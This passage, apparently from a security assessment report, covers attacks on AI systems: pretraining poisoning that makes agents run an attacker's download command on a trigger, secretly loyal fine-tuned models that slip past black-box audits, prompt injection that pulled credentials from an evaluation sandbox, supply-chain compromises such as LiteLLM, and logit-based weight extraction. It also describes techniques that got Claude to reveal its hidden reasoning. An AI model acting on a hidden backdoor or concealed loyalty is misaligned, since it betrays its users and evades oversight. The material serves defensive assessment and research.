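A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a backdoor planted during pre-training could survive later training on clean data. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained each model, using only clean data, into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent produce a command to download a script from the attacker's address and run it. Since the attacker could change the script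 at any time, the same command could be used for many attacks.

The experiment tested two triggers. One was a row of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. Poison worked best when it stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. With this kind of poison, even after all the clean training, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the punctuation marks. When the poison consisted of sample conversations instead, the figures were 3.2% and zero. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

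This attack used roughly 500,000 short poisoned documents (0.1% of the data), far more than Souly's. When Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500, the largest agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts with the punctuation trigger, though they tested this in only one training run. The attack shows that a harmful action can survive later training, but nobody has yet made one work reliably with a few hundred web documents.

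The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues' attack grew stronger with every increase in size, and they expect it to be at least as effective on the largest commercial models. In Graf and colleagues' work on brand preferences, by contrast, larger models kept less of the bias after fine-tuning on clean conversations. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shift shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Clean fine-tuning may overwrite a general opinion more easily than a rule about a rare trigger. Both teams, like Souly's, worked with models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

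Getting documents into the training data remains a serious obstacle. At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to insert 250 poisoned documents, which is possible with automated tools. Inserting 500,000 would take comments on about 385 million pages, which would be hard to hide. Even 190,000 is probably too low, because Graf and colleagues' comments averaged under 40 words and Souly's documents were much longer. Anthropic argues that attackers were always limited more by access to the data than by the number of documents they needed.

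By 2023, Carlini and colleagues had shown that an attacker could cheaply place material in well-known datasets. Later experiments showed that poisoned material can also come in through ordinary websites, that a small number of documents can be enough for a simple backdoor, and that poisoning can make a working agent take a harmful action.

### Real cases and the Pravda network

There is much less evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset in 2023, and ANSSI, writing about generative AI in 2026, knew of no poisoning incident. However, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that later let users bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Its source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. The case is suggestive at most,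 because a successful bypass does not prove that the planted text caused it.

The best-known suspected state effort is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) recounts that the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, and that other researchers counted over 3.6 million articles from that year. Few people seem to read the sites, and The Decoder reported fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. Many researchers therefore suspect that the articles are meant for crawlers, a practice they call "LLM grooming".

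A chatbot might repeat a Pravda story because it learned the story in training, or because it found the article in a live web search. Only the first is poisoning, and most studies of chatbot answers cannot distinguish the two. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised the report in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* for using obscure prompts, publishing too little of its method, and counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

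The researchers ran their own test in April 2025, with 13 prompts and four chatbots. Of 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Nearly all the citations came from very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered. They concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information and had probably not been groomed. The sample was small, and all four chatbots could search the web, so the result is weak evidence about what the models had learned in training.

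Studies of the data give more reason for concern. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. Its follow-up, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), counted about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

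A model does not necessarily learn the material in the archive. DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had memorised known articles by giving it their openings and checking whether it could complete the rest. The model reproduced a false story from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from a different Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. DFRLab could not properly test for Pravda because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of Pravda's articles appeared.

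There is firmer evidence that states influence models through open channels. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined searches of open training data with pre-training experiments and tests of commercial models. They conclude that government control of the media already affects what models produce. A government that controls much of the news in a language also controls much of the training text, so it does not need a covert campaign. For Pravda, the evidence points to an apparent attempt and growing exposure, but does not yet show that the network has changed a model.

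### Concealed loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne expect a more ambitious form of attack in future, though nobody has documented a real case. An attacker would train a model to secretly pursue the interests of a person, company or state in many situations, without a fixed trigger. For instance, a coding model might add weaknesses only to a rival country's software. They judge that the models available when they wrote lacked the awareness and independence to scheme in this way, but that later models may have both.

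To test a narrow secret loyalty, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. When a user held extreme views and proposed violence or sabotage that would benefit one particular politician, the model encouraged the plan in about 70% of test conversations. It almost never did so when the conversation concerned another politician or lacked the extreme views.

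The researchers then tried to discover the loyalty by questioning the models in five ways, without access to the weights. They found nothing unless the questions named the politician, and even then no method succeeded more than 17% of the time. The loyalty may have been hard to find partly because it appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those used in training, which also makes it less useful to an attacker. The researchers controlled all the fine-tuning data, unlike an outsider posting on the web. The experiment shows that auditors could miss such a loyalty, but gives little evidence about how soon anyone could plant a general one.

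### What an assessor checks

The first defense is to record each dataset's provenance, which covers where it came from, who could change it before collection, and what the developer did to it afterwards. For datasets that list web addresses, the publisher can record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who downloads the file can then check it against the hash, and Carlini and colleagues supplied code for this check to the most popular dataset downloader. To counter malicious edits timed to land just before a page is copied, a dataset builder can copy pages in random order, or hold back new edits until moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones.

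A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the hash, but the file may already have been poisoned by then. A page on a reputable site may also contain text that its owner did not write. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive copies of a page to spot new material.

Filtering works best against known sources. The developers of TildeOpen, for example, removed domains under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network. A list of domains cannot catch the same claims when they reappear on Wikipedia or on a new site, so developers also need to examine the text. Existing quality filters do not do this well. In Graf and colleagues' test, they removed most pages with planted comments but also a similar proportion of pages with genuine comments.

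The rarity of poison makes it harder to find. Souly's largest training set contained 250 poisoned documents in a total equivalent to about 155 million documents of the same length. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automated filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would produce 155,000 false alarms. Lamerton and Roger had more success asking a language model to rate training conversations for signs of trouble. In their most diluted dataset, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was poisoned. But poison made up about 3% of that dataset, nearly 20,000 times its share in Souly's.

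Trigger tests check the finished model by trying likely triggers or using software to search for strings that make a suspicious output more probable. The problem becomes manageable if the tester already has inputs correctly labelled by whether they set off the backdoor. In the experiments in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), a defender needed about as many labelled examples as the attacker had used. Real defenders seldom have such labels, because they do not know what the backdoor does. A test that finds nothing therefore rules out only the triggers and behaviours it covered. Testers with access to the weights can also look for unusual patterns inside the model. This has exposed some deliberately planted backdoors, but it is unclear whether it works when the attacker has trained the model to avoid detection.

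Because all these checks can fail, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what a deployed agent can do. Developers can run it in an isolated environment, give it few permissions, and require a person to approve risky commands. These limits stop a malicious download whatever the trigger, but they don't prevent a biased answer.

The manufacturer in the earlier example cannot inspect its rented model's training data. It can ask which sources the supplier used, how the supplier screened them and who tested the model, but it should expect incomplete answers. It has more control over the chatbot's permissions. If the chatbot can only search documents and write replies, a backdoor like Hu's cannot make it run a command.

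## Breaking into the systems and suppliers that build AI

An attacker who breaks into an AI developer's computers can immediately copy the model, read the source code or steal passwords, whereas one who poisons training data has to wait for a developer to collect it and train a model on it. Most of the break-in methods are ordinary hacking. AI development adds some ways in, because developers routinely download models, software packages and tools that strangers have published.

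Attackers have mostly targeted the software around a model. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the leading models as highly resistant to direct compromise. It found more weaknesses in the libraries that link programs to models, the connectors that give models access to data, and the add-ons that extend AI agents.

### Model files that run code

Some model files can run programs when opened, even though a trained model consists mainly of numbers. This is because of how Python, the main programming language of AI development, saves data.

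Python's built-in pickle format can save almost any object in a program. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out in order when someone loads the file. One kind of instruction makes Python call a named function. A legitimate model file might use it to create an empty grid for the model's weights, but an attacker can use it to run operating-system commands. Those commands run with all the permissions of the person who loaded the file, before the model has processed any input.

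PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, relied on pickle for years. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has blocked calls to any function outside a short approved list by default. Developers can switch this protection off, and many older projects never had it. Earlier versions offered the protection as an option, but a flaw let a specially made file bypass it.

The safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. A safetensors file starts with a description of each block of numbers, including its name, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. Loading the file can run code only if the program reading it has a flaw. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is in the numbers themselves. Some models also come with separate Python files that define their structure, and a user who agrees to run those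 files takes the same risk as with pickle.

Automatic scanners catch many malicious files but not all. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported that two malicious models had got past the scanner on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The attackers had put their commands at the start of a pickle file and damaged the rest. The scanner could not process the damaged file properly, but Python ran the commands before reaching the damage. A developer who must use an untrusted pickle file should therefore open it on an isolated machine with no passwords or keys and convert it to a safer format there.

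### How a poisoned package spreads

Programmers build software largely from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Each package may need several others, so a program that lists ten packages can install hundreds. Unless the programmer has fixed, or "pinned", the version of each package, the installer usually fetches the newest compatible version.

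An attacker can exploit this in five steps:

1. Steal the credentials of someone who maintains a popular package.
2. Publish a new version that works normally but also contains malware.
3. Wait for programmers and automatic systems to install the update.
4. Use the malware to collect passwords, keys and tokens from their machines.
5. Look among these for the credentials of other package maintainers, and start again.

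A worm is malware that carries out the whole cycle by itself. The FBI alert *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2 July 2026) describes one called Mini Shai-Hulud that spread through npm and PyPI.

Build pipelines, the automated steps that test, package and publish new code, are especially useful to attackers. They install packages many times a day with nobody watching, and they often hold the credentials needed to publish the finished software. Malware that runs in a pipeline for a few seconds can steal those credentials, which the attacker can then use to poison the next package.

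Attackers can also take over a maintainer's account through its recovery email address. The FBI warns that they look for npm maintainers whose recovery address uses an expired domain. The attacker buys the domain, as in the dataset attack that Carlini and colleagues described, and can then receive the password-reset message.

### Registering the names that models invent

Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. The names sound plausible because the model has combined words that often appear in real package names. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note which invented names keep coming up, and publish a package containing malware under one of them. A programmer who follows the same recommendation will install the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

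Attackers can register package names that AI models invent, but the attack depends on models repeating their mistakes. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models and found that about a fifth of the recommended packages did not exist. They then reran 500 of the prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name appeared every time, so an attacker could easily have chosen which names to register.

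In an earlier test, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security registered an empty package under a name that models kept inventing, `huggingface-cli`. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and an Alibaba repository included instructions to install it.

Both tests used models that are well out of date, and the commercial models in Spracklen's test made the mistake much less often than the open ones. Current models probably do better. However, many programmers now let an AI agent install packages without asking, so no one has a chance to notice an odd name. Checking that a package exists does not help, because by then the attacker has registered it. A safer rule is to let agents install only packages that a person has already approved.

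### Why attackers prize gateways

An organisation that uses several AI models often puts a gateway in front of them. An employee's program sends its question to the gateway with an internal key. The gateway checks that key and the department's budget, then replaces the internal key with the AI provider's key. It forwards the question and records the cost. Programmers then connect to only one system, and managers can see who is spending what.

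A gateway also keeps an organisation's keys for every provider in one place. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, connects to more than 100 models. Someone who breaks into it may obtain the organisation's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and may be able to read questions and answers as they pass through.

According to Anthropic, criminals can sell stolen AI keys, use them to run attacks at the victim's expense, and hide behind the victim's name while doing so. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with that of the real owners. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that someone with access to a company's internal AI tools could use them to search the company's documents for secrets.

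Gateways also have ordinary software flaws. Notices from LiteLLM in 2026 describe a flaw in the code that checked users' keys that could let specially written input reach the database as a command. Another flaw let outsiders reach protected management pages under certain conditions. In March, the developers found that, even without an attack, a logging error could copy keys in readable form into spending records, where administrators could see them.

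### The TeamPCP campaign

In 2026, a criminal network called TeamPCP used poisoned packages in attacks that affected much of the software industry. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, traces its rise to late 2025. A Google analyst told Krebs that the network was a community of skilled people around one central figure, with no formal structure.

The best-documented part of the campaign began with Trivy, a free tool that scans software for known flaws. Trivy's developers had replaced only some of their credentials after an earlier theft. On 19 March, TeamPCP used a credential that still worked to overwrite published Trivy code with a malicious version, according to the security company NopalCyber (2026).

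LiteLLM's build pipeline ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by two of LiteLLM's founders, explains three weaknesses that allowed the break-in. LiteLLM had not pinned the Trivy version, so the pipeline fetched the malicious one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so a scanner could see secrets meant for other steps. The credentials for publishing LiteLLM were also stored permanently in that environment. The malicious scanner read them, so the attackers could publish under LiteLLM's name.

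The attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted what it found and sent it to a website with a name resembling LiteLLM's. In the first version, the malware was in the gateway's code. The second also included a file named `litellm_init.pth`. Python runs certain lines in `.pth` files whenever it starts, so the malware ran every time anyone used Python in that environment, even for something unrelated to LiteLLM.

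LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital reported in an alert that this happened at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's advice covers the longer period, telling anyone who installed an unpinned version before 16:00 UTC that they may be affected. That includes people who did not know about LiteLLM but used an agent framework that installed it.

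The FBI says TeamPCP also tampered with KICS, another security scanner, and a package from the communications company Telnyx. In May, attackers spread Mini Shai-Hulud through more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including one for connecting to the French AI company Mistral. That month TeamPCP also claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 code repositories belonging to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers keep their code. The attackers got in through a GitHub developer who had installed an infected extension.

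#### Selling the access

TeamPCP collected more credentials than it could use itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group says TeamPCP made money from them by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. The FBI reports that TeamPCP also published victims' names on a leak site and threatened to release their data.

In May, after the source code of its worm appeared online, TeamPCP announced a contest with a $1,000 prize for the largest supply chain attack, scored by how often people downloaded the packages each entrant had infected. Krebs quotes the security company Dataminr as concluding that the prize mattered less than the recruiting, because TeamPCP planned to buy any useful access the contestants obtained.

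Attackers trade stolen access, so the people who use a stolen key may not be those who stole it, and they may act months after the theft. The FBI therefore advises victims to treat stolen credentials as a lasting risk.

#### Arrests and disputed totals

On 26 August, Australian police, who had been investigating since April in parallel with the FBI, searched homes in Western Australia and charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police consider both men principal members of the group. The charges are still allegations. An FBI official said at the press conference that investigators were looking at other suspects in several countries (*AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*, transcribed by ramimac.me, 2026).

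Police estimate that the campaign may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations. They also estimate that it stole over half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. The security company CloudSEK gives a larger figure of 2,500 organisations, which Krebs repeats as the number whose secrets the LiteLLM attack harvested. But CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) says the figure is a reconstruction of who was exposed and does not show that the malware ran in every case. The police estimate is better to use, although it also includes potential victims.

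Martin lists GitHub and the European Commission among the victims, and *Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026) adds OpenAI. The FBI and the Australian police describe stolen credentials and data but do not allege that the group stole any model weights.

### The second LiteLLM attack

On 21 October, eight weeks after the arrests, somebody compromised LiteLLM again. Since March, its developers had pinned components to specific versions, divided the pipeline into isolated parts and started signing their container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. A signature lets users check that a file came from the developer and that nobody has changed it since.

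This time the attackers got LiteLLM's own pipeline to produce the malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May and that led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. The attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious code and to approve it, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Requiring a second person to approve each change offers little protection if one attacker can act as both people.

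| | 24 March | 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | A malicious scanner read the publishing credentials | An exposed master key led to three stolen GitHub tokens |
| How the attackers published | They uploaded packages directly to PyPI | LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the release |
| Time on PyPI | 40 minutes or three hours, depending on the account | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official container images | Safe, because they used pinned versions | Infected, including the one labelled "latest" |

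*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the times for October. The malware was also better suited to its target, taking the AI providers' keys from the gateway's database and login tokens from AI coding tools, as well as the usual passwords and cloud keys.

Signing would have helped in March, when the attackers bypassed the pipeline and could not have produced a valid signature. It did not help in October, because a signature shows where a file came from, not whether its code is safe. An assessor should therefore ask who can start a signed release as well as whether the supplier signs its files. In November LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key. That leaves one less secret to steal, but would not by itself stop someone who controlled the pipeline.

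### Coding tools and their connectors

An AI coding tool reads a programmer's files, writes code and often runs commands, usually with the same permissions as the programmer. It also stores tokens for the AI service and sometimes for code repositories and cloud systems. Malware that reaches the programmer's computer can steal all of these tokens, as the October attack showed.

Some attackers distribute fake versions of AI tools. Anthropic describes websites that offered cheap access to several companies' models and persuaded visitors to install what looked like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The program stole visitors' credentials and kept sending new ones whenever they logged in again, so changing a password didn't end the theft. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted "Claude" access that connected customers to a different model, while its software stole their real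 Claude accounts for resale.

Attackers can also break in through add-ons. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can load "skills", small packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that in early 2026 attackers distributed malicious packages disguised as skills. Because OpenClaw has wide access to the computer it runs on, a malicious skill could run programs or copy files. OpenClaw's public marketplace now automatically scans every skill and blocks those that look malicious. The scan may miss a well-hidden attack, and it doesn't cover skills from other sources.

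Connectors link a model to outside tools such as a calendar or a database. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced. In April 2026, the company OX Security warned that one part of Anthropic's MCP software would run whatever command it received when starting a local connector. This is dangerous if a program lets outsiders supply the command. LiteLLM had such a feature, though using it required a valid key, and its developers now restrict it to administrators. An assessor should treat adding a connector like installing a program, even when it takes only one line in a settings file.

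### Stealing the model itself

A model's weights are ordinary files, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the owner's safeguards. If the weights are stored in the cloud, a stolen cloud key with the right permissions may be enough to download them.

A model's large file size gives it limited protection against theft. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in about 19 minutes, and a model with a trillion weights in about four and a half hours. Criminals already move this much data, and Anthropic reports that ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology company. If the owner limited outgoing traffic from the storage system to 10 megabits per second, copying the larger model would take over 18 days, giving staff far more time to notice.

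Thieves may also want the code and know-how behind a model, or the system prompt that shapes a product. These are much smaller and easier to hide in normal traffic. A company may also keep them in more places, such as code repositories and gateway logs. (A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without any break-in, by questioning it through its public interface.)

#### The engineer who copied Google's designs

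The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows that an insider needs little hacking to take confidential files. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding copied such files between May 2022 and April 2023 while forming ties with technology companies in China, including one he founded. He already had permission to read the files. Prosecutors said that, to avoid detection, he pasted their contents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

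In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The stolen documents described Google's AI chips, the network equipment connecting them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The charges did not concern the weights of any trained model, but the stolen designs could save a competitor years of work, and unlike a stolen model, they don't go out of date when the next model is released.

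Google's network security could not have kept Ding out, and a ban on copying whole files would have missed text pasted into notes. Monitoring for unusual uploads to personal accounts would have been more likely to work, as would limiting how many engineers could read the complete designs, though that limit makes collaboration harder.

#### The search for an unreleased model

Anthropic's report describes an outsider who tried to access a model before its release. The Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies. In one of those intrusions, the attacker stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it.

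The attacker then targeted a company that supplied AI services and ran an automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted material safely. The attacker put malicious instructions into the material under evaluation and used them to extract credentials stored in the sandbox, including the supplier's working keys for several AI providers. The attacker immediately began using the stolen keys for further attacks against the same supplier and others. A second campaign tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

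The attacker wanted to use an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes to it. Anthropic says that all of them failed and that its own systems were never compromised. Its account of the failure deserves more caution than its account of the supplier's losses, because Anthropic is describing its own security. Even if a route had worked, the attacker could probably only have queried the model. Copying its weights would have required a much deeper intrusion.

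The sandbox was meant to contain dangerous material, but somebody had stored valuable keys in it. The supplier could have limited the loss by giving the sandbox a temporary key with a small spending limit and access only to the models under test.

Attackers can also steal data from many companies by breaking into one supplier. A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A developer may protect its own network well and still lose data through an evaluator, a data-labelling company or a hosting provider.

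### What an assessor checks

An assessor first needs a list of everything the system depends on, which for ordinary software is called a software bill of materials. An AI system's list should also cover models, datasets, browser and editor extensions, agent skills and connectors. It has to include the packages that other packages install, since many people who received the malicious version of LiteLLM had never chosen to install it. The list should give each item's exact version, its source and the person responsible for updating it.

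A version label such as "latest" can point to new code at any time, so the FBI recommends identifying build tools by a hash instead. It also recommends waiting, for example seven days, before installing a new package version. Both malicious LiteLLM releases were removed well within that time. But waiting also delays security fixes. LiteLLM's developers warn that attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its published fix, and they have started giving some customers the most serious fixes privately first. A sensible compromise is to delay routine updates and let someone review and install urgent fixes early.

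For models, the assessor should check that the organisation prefers formats without executable instructions, opens files in other formats in isolation, and compares each file's hash or signature with the supplier's. As with datasets, a match doesn't rule out that the file was bad from the start.

Keys need the most detailed questions:

- Does each application have its own key, with a spending limit and only the permissions it needs?
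- Do the credentials for publishing software expire after each use?
- Can one stolen account both submit a change and approve it?
- Does the organisation search its public code, apps and container images for keys?
- After a break-in, can it find and cancel every old key?

The Trivy attack succeeded because one stolen key still worked. Anthropic also found that intruders create new keys inside a victim's cloud account. These keep working after the victim replaces the stolen ones, so staff have to look for them as well.

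To assess the risk from insiders, the assessor should find out who can read the weights, designs and system prompts, and how many of those people need that access. The organisation should log bulk copying and uploads to personal accounts, and review the access of anyone about to leave. Contractors and suppliers with similar access need the same checks.

The manufacturer in the earlier example has no model weights to lose, so it should concentrate on protecting its provider key and the search software that reads its contracts and personnel files. If it adds a gateway, the gateway should run on a separate machine from the document index so that malware in the gateway cannot simply read the files.

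### Traces that intrusions leave

Investigators can look for several signs, most of which also have innocent explanations.

| Trace | What it may indicate |
|---|---|
| A file named `litellm_init.pth` or `cook.pth` among the installed Python packages | One of the malicious LiteLLM releases ran on the machine |
| A repository named `tpcp-docs` or `docs-tpcp` in the organisation's GitHub account | The worm used a stolen credential to create it |
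| A build pipeline connecting to an unfamiliar website | Malware is sending out credentials |
| A published package with no matching change in the source code | Someone bypassed the normal release process |
| An approval that the named reviewer does not remember giving | Someone is using the reviewer's token |
| A sudden rise in AI spending, or use at odd hours | Someone else has the access key |
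| New keys or accounts that nobody requested | An intruder is preparing to return |
| Large or steady transfers from the storage that holds the weights | Someone is copying the model |

Searching for the file and repository names is easy, but it finds only known attacks. The FBI warns that such details change quickly and don't prove a compromise on their own. Changes in behaviour remain useful warning signs for longer, provided the organisation knows what normal activity looks like and has kept the logs. Careful attackers will try to make their activity look normal. An intruder who uses a stolen AI key sparingly may leave no sign except a slightly higher bill, and an insider like Ding appears in the logs as an employee opening files he was allowed to read.

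After deleting malware of this kind, investigators should treat all credentials on the machine as stolen, revoke them from a clean computer, and check what each one could access. They should also check the backups before restoring anything. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report had planted malware in a victim's backups, so restoring them would have let the intruder back in.

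## Copying a model through its own interface

A competitor can learn a lot about a model just by sending it questions. Every answer reveals a little about the weights that produced it, and anyone with an account can collect answers in bulk. Attackers who try to work out the weights have so far recovered only a small part of any large commercial model, and providers have since made even that harder. Training another model to behave like the original works much better. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

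### Working out weights from output scores

A language model chooses each token by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary. It first condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is called the model's width. The final layer, a grid of weights W with one row per token, turns that list into scores:

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of h numbers, and z is the list of scores. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, its 100,000 scores depend on only 4,096 numbers, so every possible list of scores lies in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions.

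*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this fact to measure the width of commercial models. The method collects the list of scores for each of many random prompts and counts how many lists are independent. If a model had a width of 2, every list after the first two would be a weighted sum of those two. In general, the count stops rising at the model's width, h. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the estimate was within one of the true value. The same calculation recovers W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

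No provider gave out all the scores. OpenAI's interface showed the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of only the five likeliest tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token to make it likelier. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's own favourite, R. If y is the log-probability that comes back, the score of token i relative to R is:

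z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Repeating this across the vocabulary gives every score relative to R, which is all the method needs.

With OpenAI's permission, the team extracted the whole final layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Measuring the width of one version of GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, cost about $200, and they estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths but asked them not to publish the one for GPT-3.5. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated that width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

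OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had proposed several defences, including refusing requests that use both the bias and the log-probabilities, because the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. Such limits also affect honest customers, some of whom used the bias to keep a model's output in a fixed format.

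The attack recovers only one layer, which in the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond that layer. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) examines the theft of whole models, but only for a mathematically simpler family. For an assessor, Carlini's attack matters mainly because it shows that a minor feature of an interface can leak part of a model.

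### Training a model on another's answers

In distillation, developers call the original model the teacher and the copy the student. A typical campaign has five steps:

1. Write or collect prompts that exercise the wanted abilities, such as fixing faults in software.
2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers.
3. Discard bad answers, for example by running the code or asking a model to grade it.
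4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.
5. Let the student attempt new tasks, and use the teacher's marks to train it further.

The fourth step adjusts the student's weights θ to make this loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)), summed over every token of every answer

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the token the teacher generated at position t. The loss falls as the student assigns a higher probability to each of these tokens.

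A developer that distils its own model can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. An outsider usually sees only the text. For a given prompt, however, the average loss over many sampled answers is:

H(T) + KL(T ‖ p_θ)

T stands for the teacher's probabilities. H(T) measures how varied the teacher's answers are, which the student cannot change. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when they match. Training on text alone therefore also pushes the student towards the teacher's probabilities, though it needs more examples than training on the scores. Hiding the scores protects the final layer but does not prevent distillation.

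The student may be too small to match the teacher, and it may do badly on kinds of prompts that the copier never sent. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios allowed for this in April 2026 when he said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported.

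### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

If a teacher model solves a difficult equation and replies only "17", the student model can memorise that answer, which will not help it with the next equation. A reasoning trace, the working that a model produces before it answers, may be thousands of tokens long. The student is trained to predict every token, so it also learns to choose a method, carry out each step and check for mistakes, and it can use those skills on other problems.

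Anthropic says that when a distilled model gets better at reasoning, it also improves at tasks the copier did not target. In Anthropic's own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or hacking work even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. The original model's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible because many tasks use reasoning.

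Many providers now show customers a summary instead of the full reasoning trace, and copiers look for ways to get the full reasoning. Anthropic says Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Another company asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. A third tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

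Claude returns a "thinking signature", a reference meant to let a later request use Claude's reasoning without revealing it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

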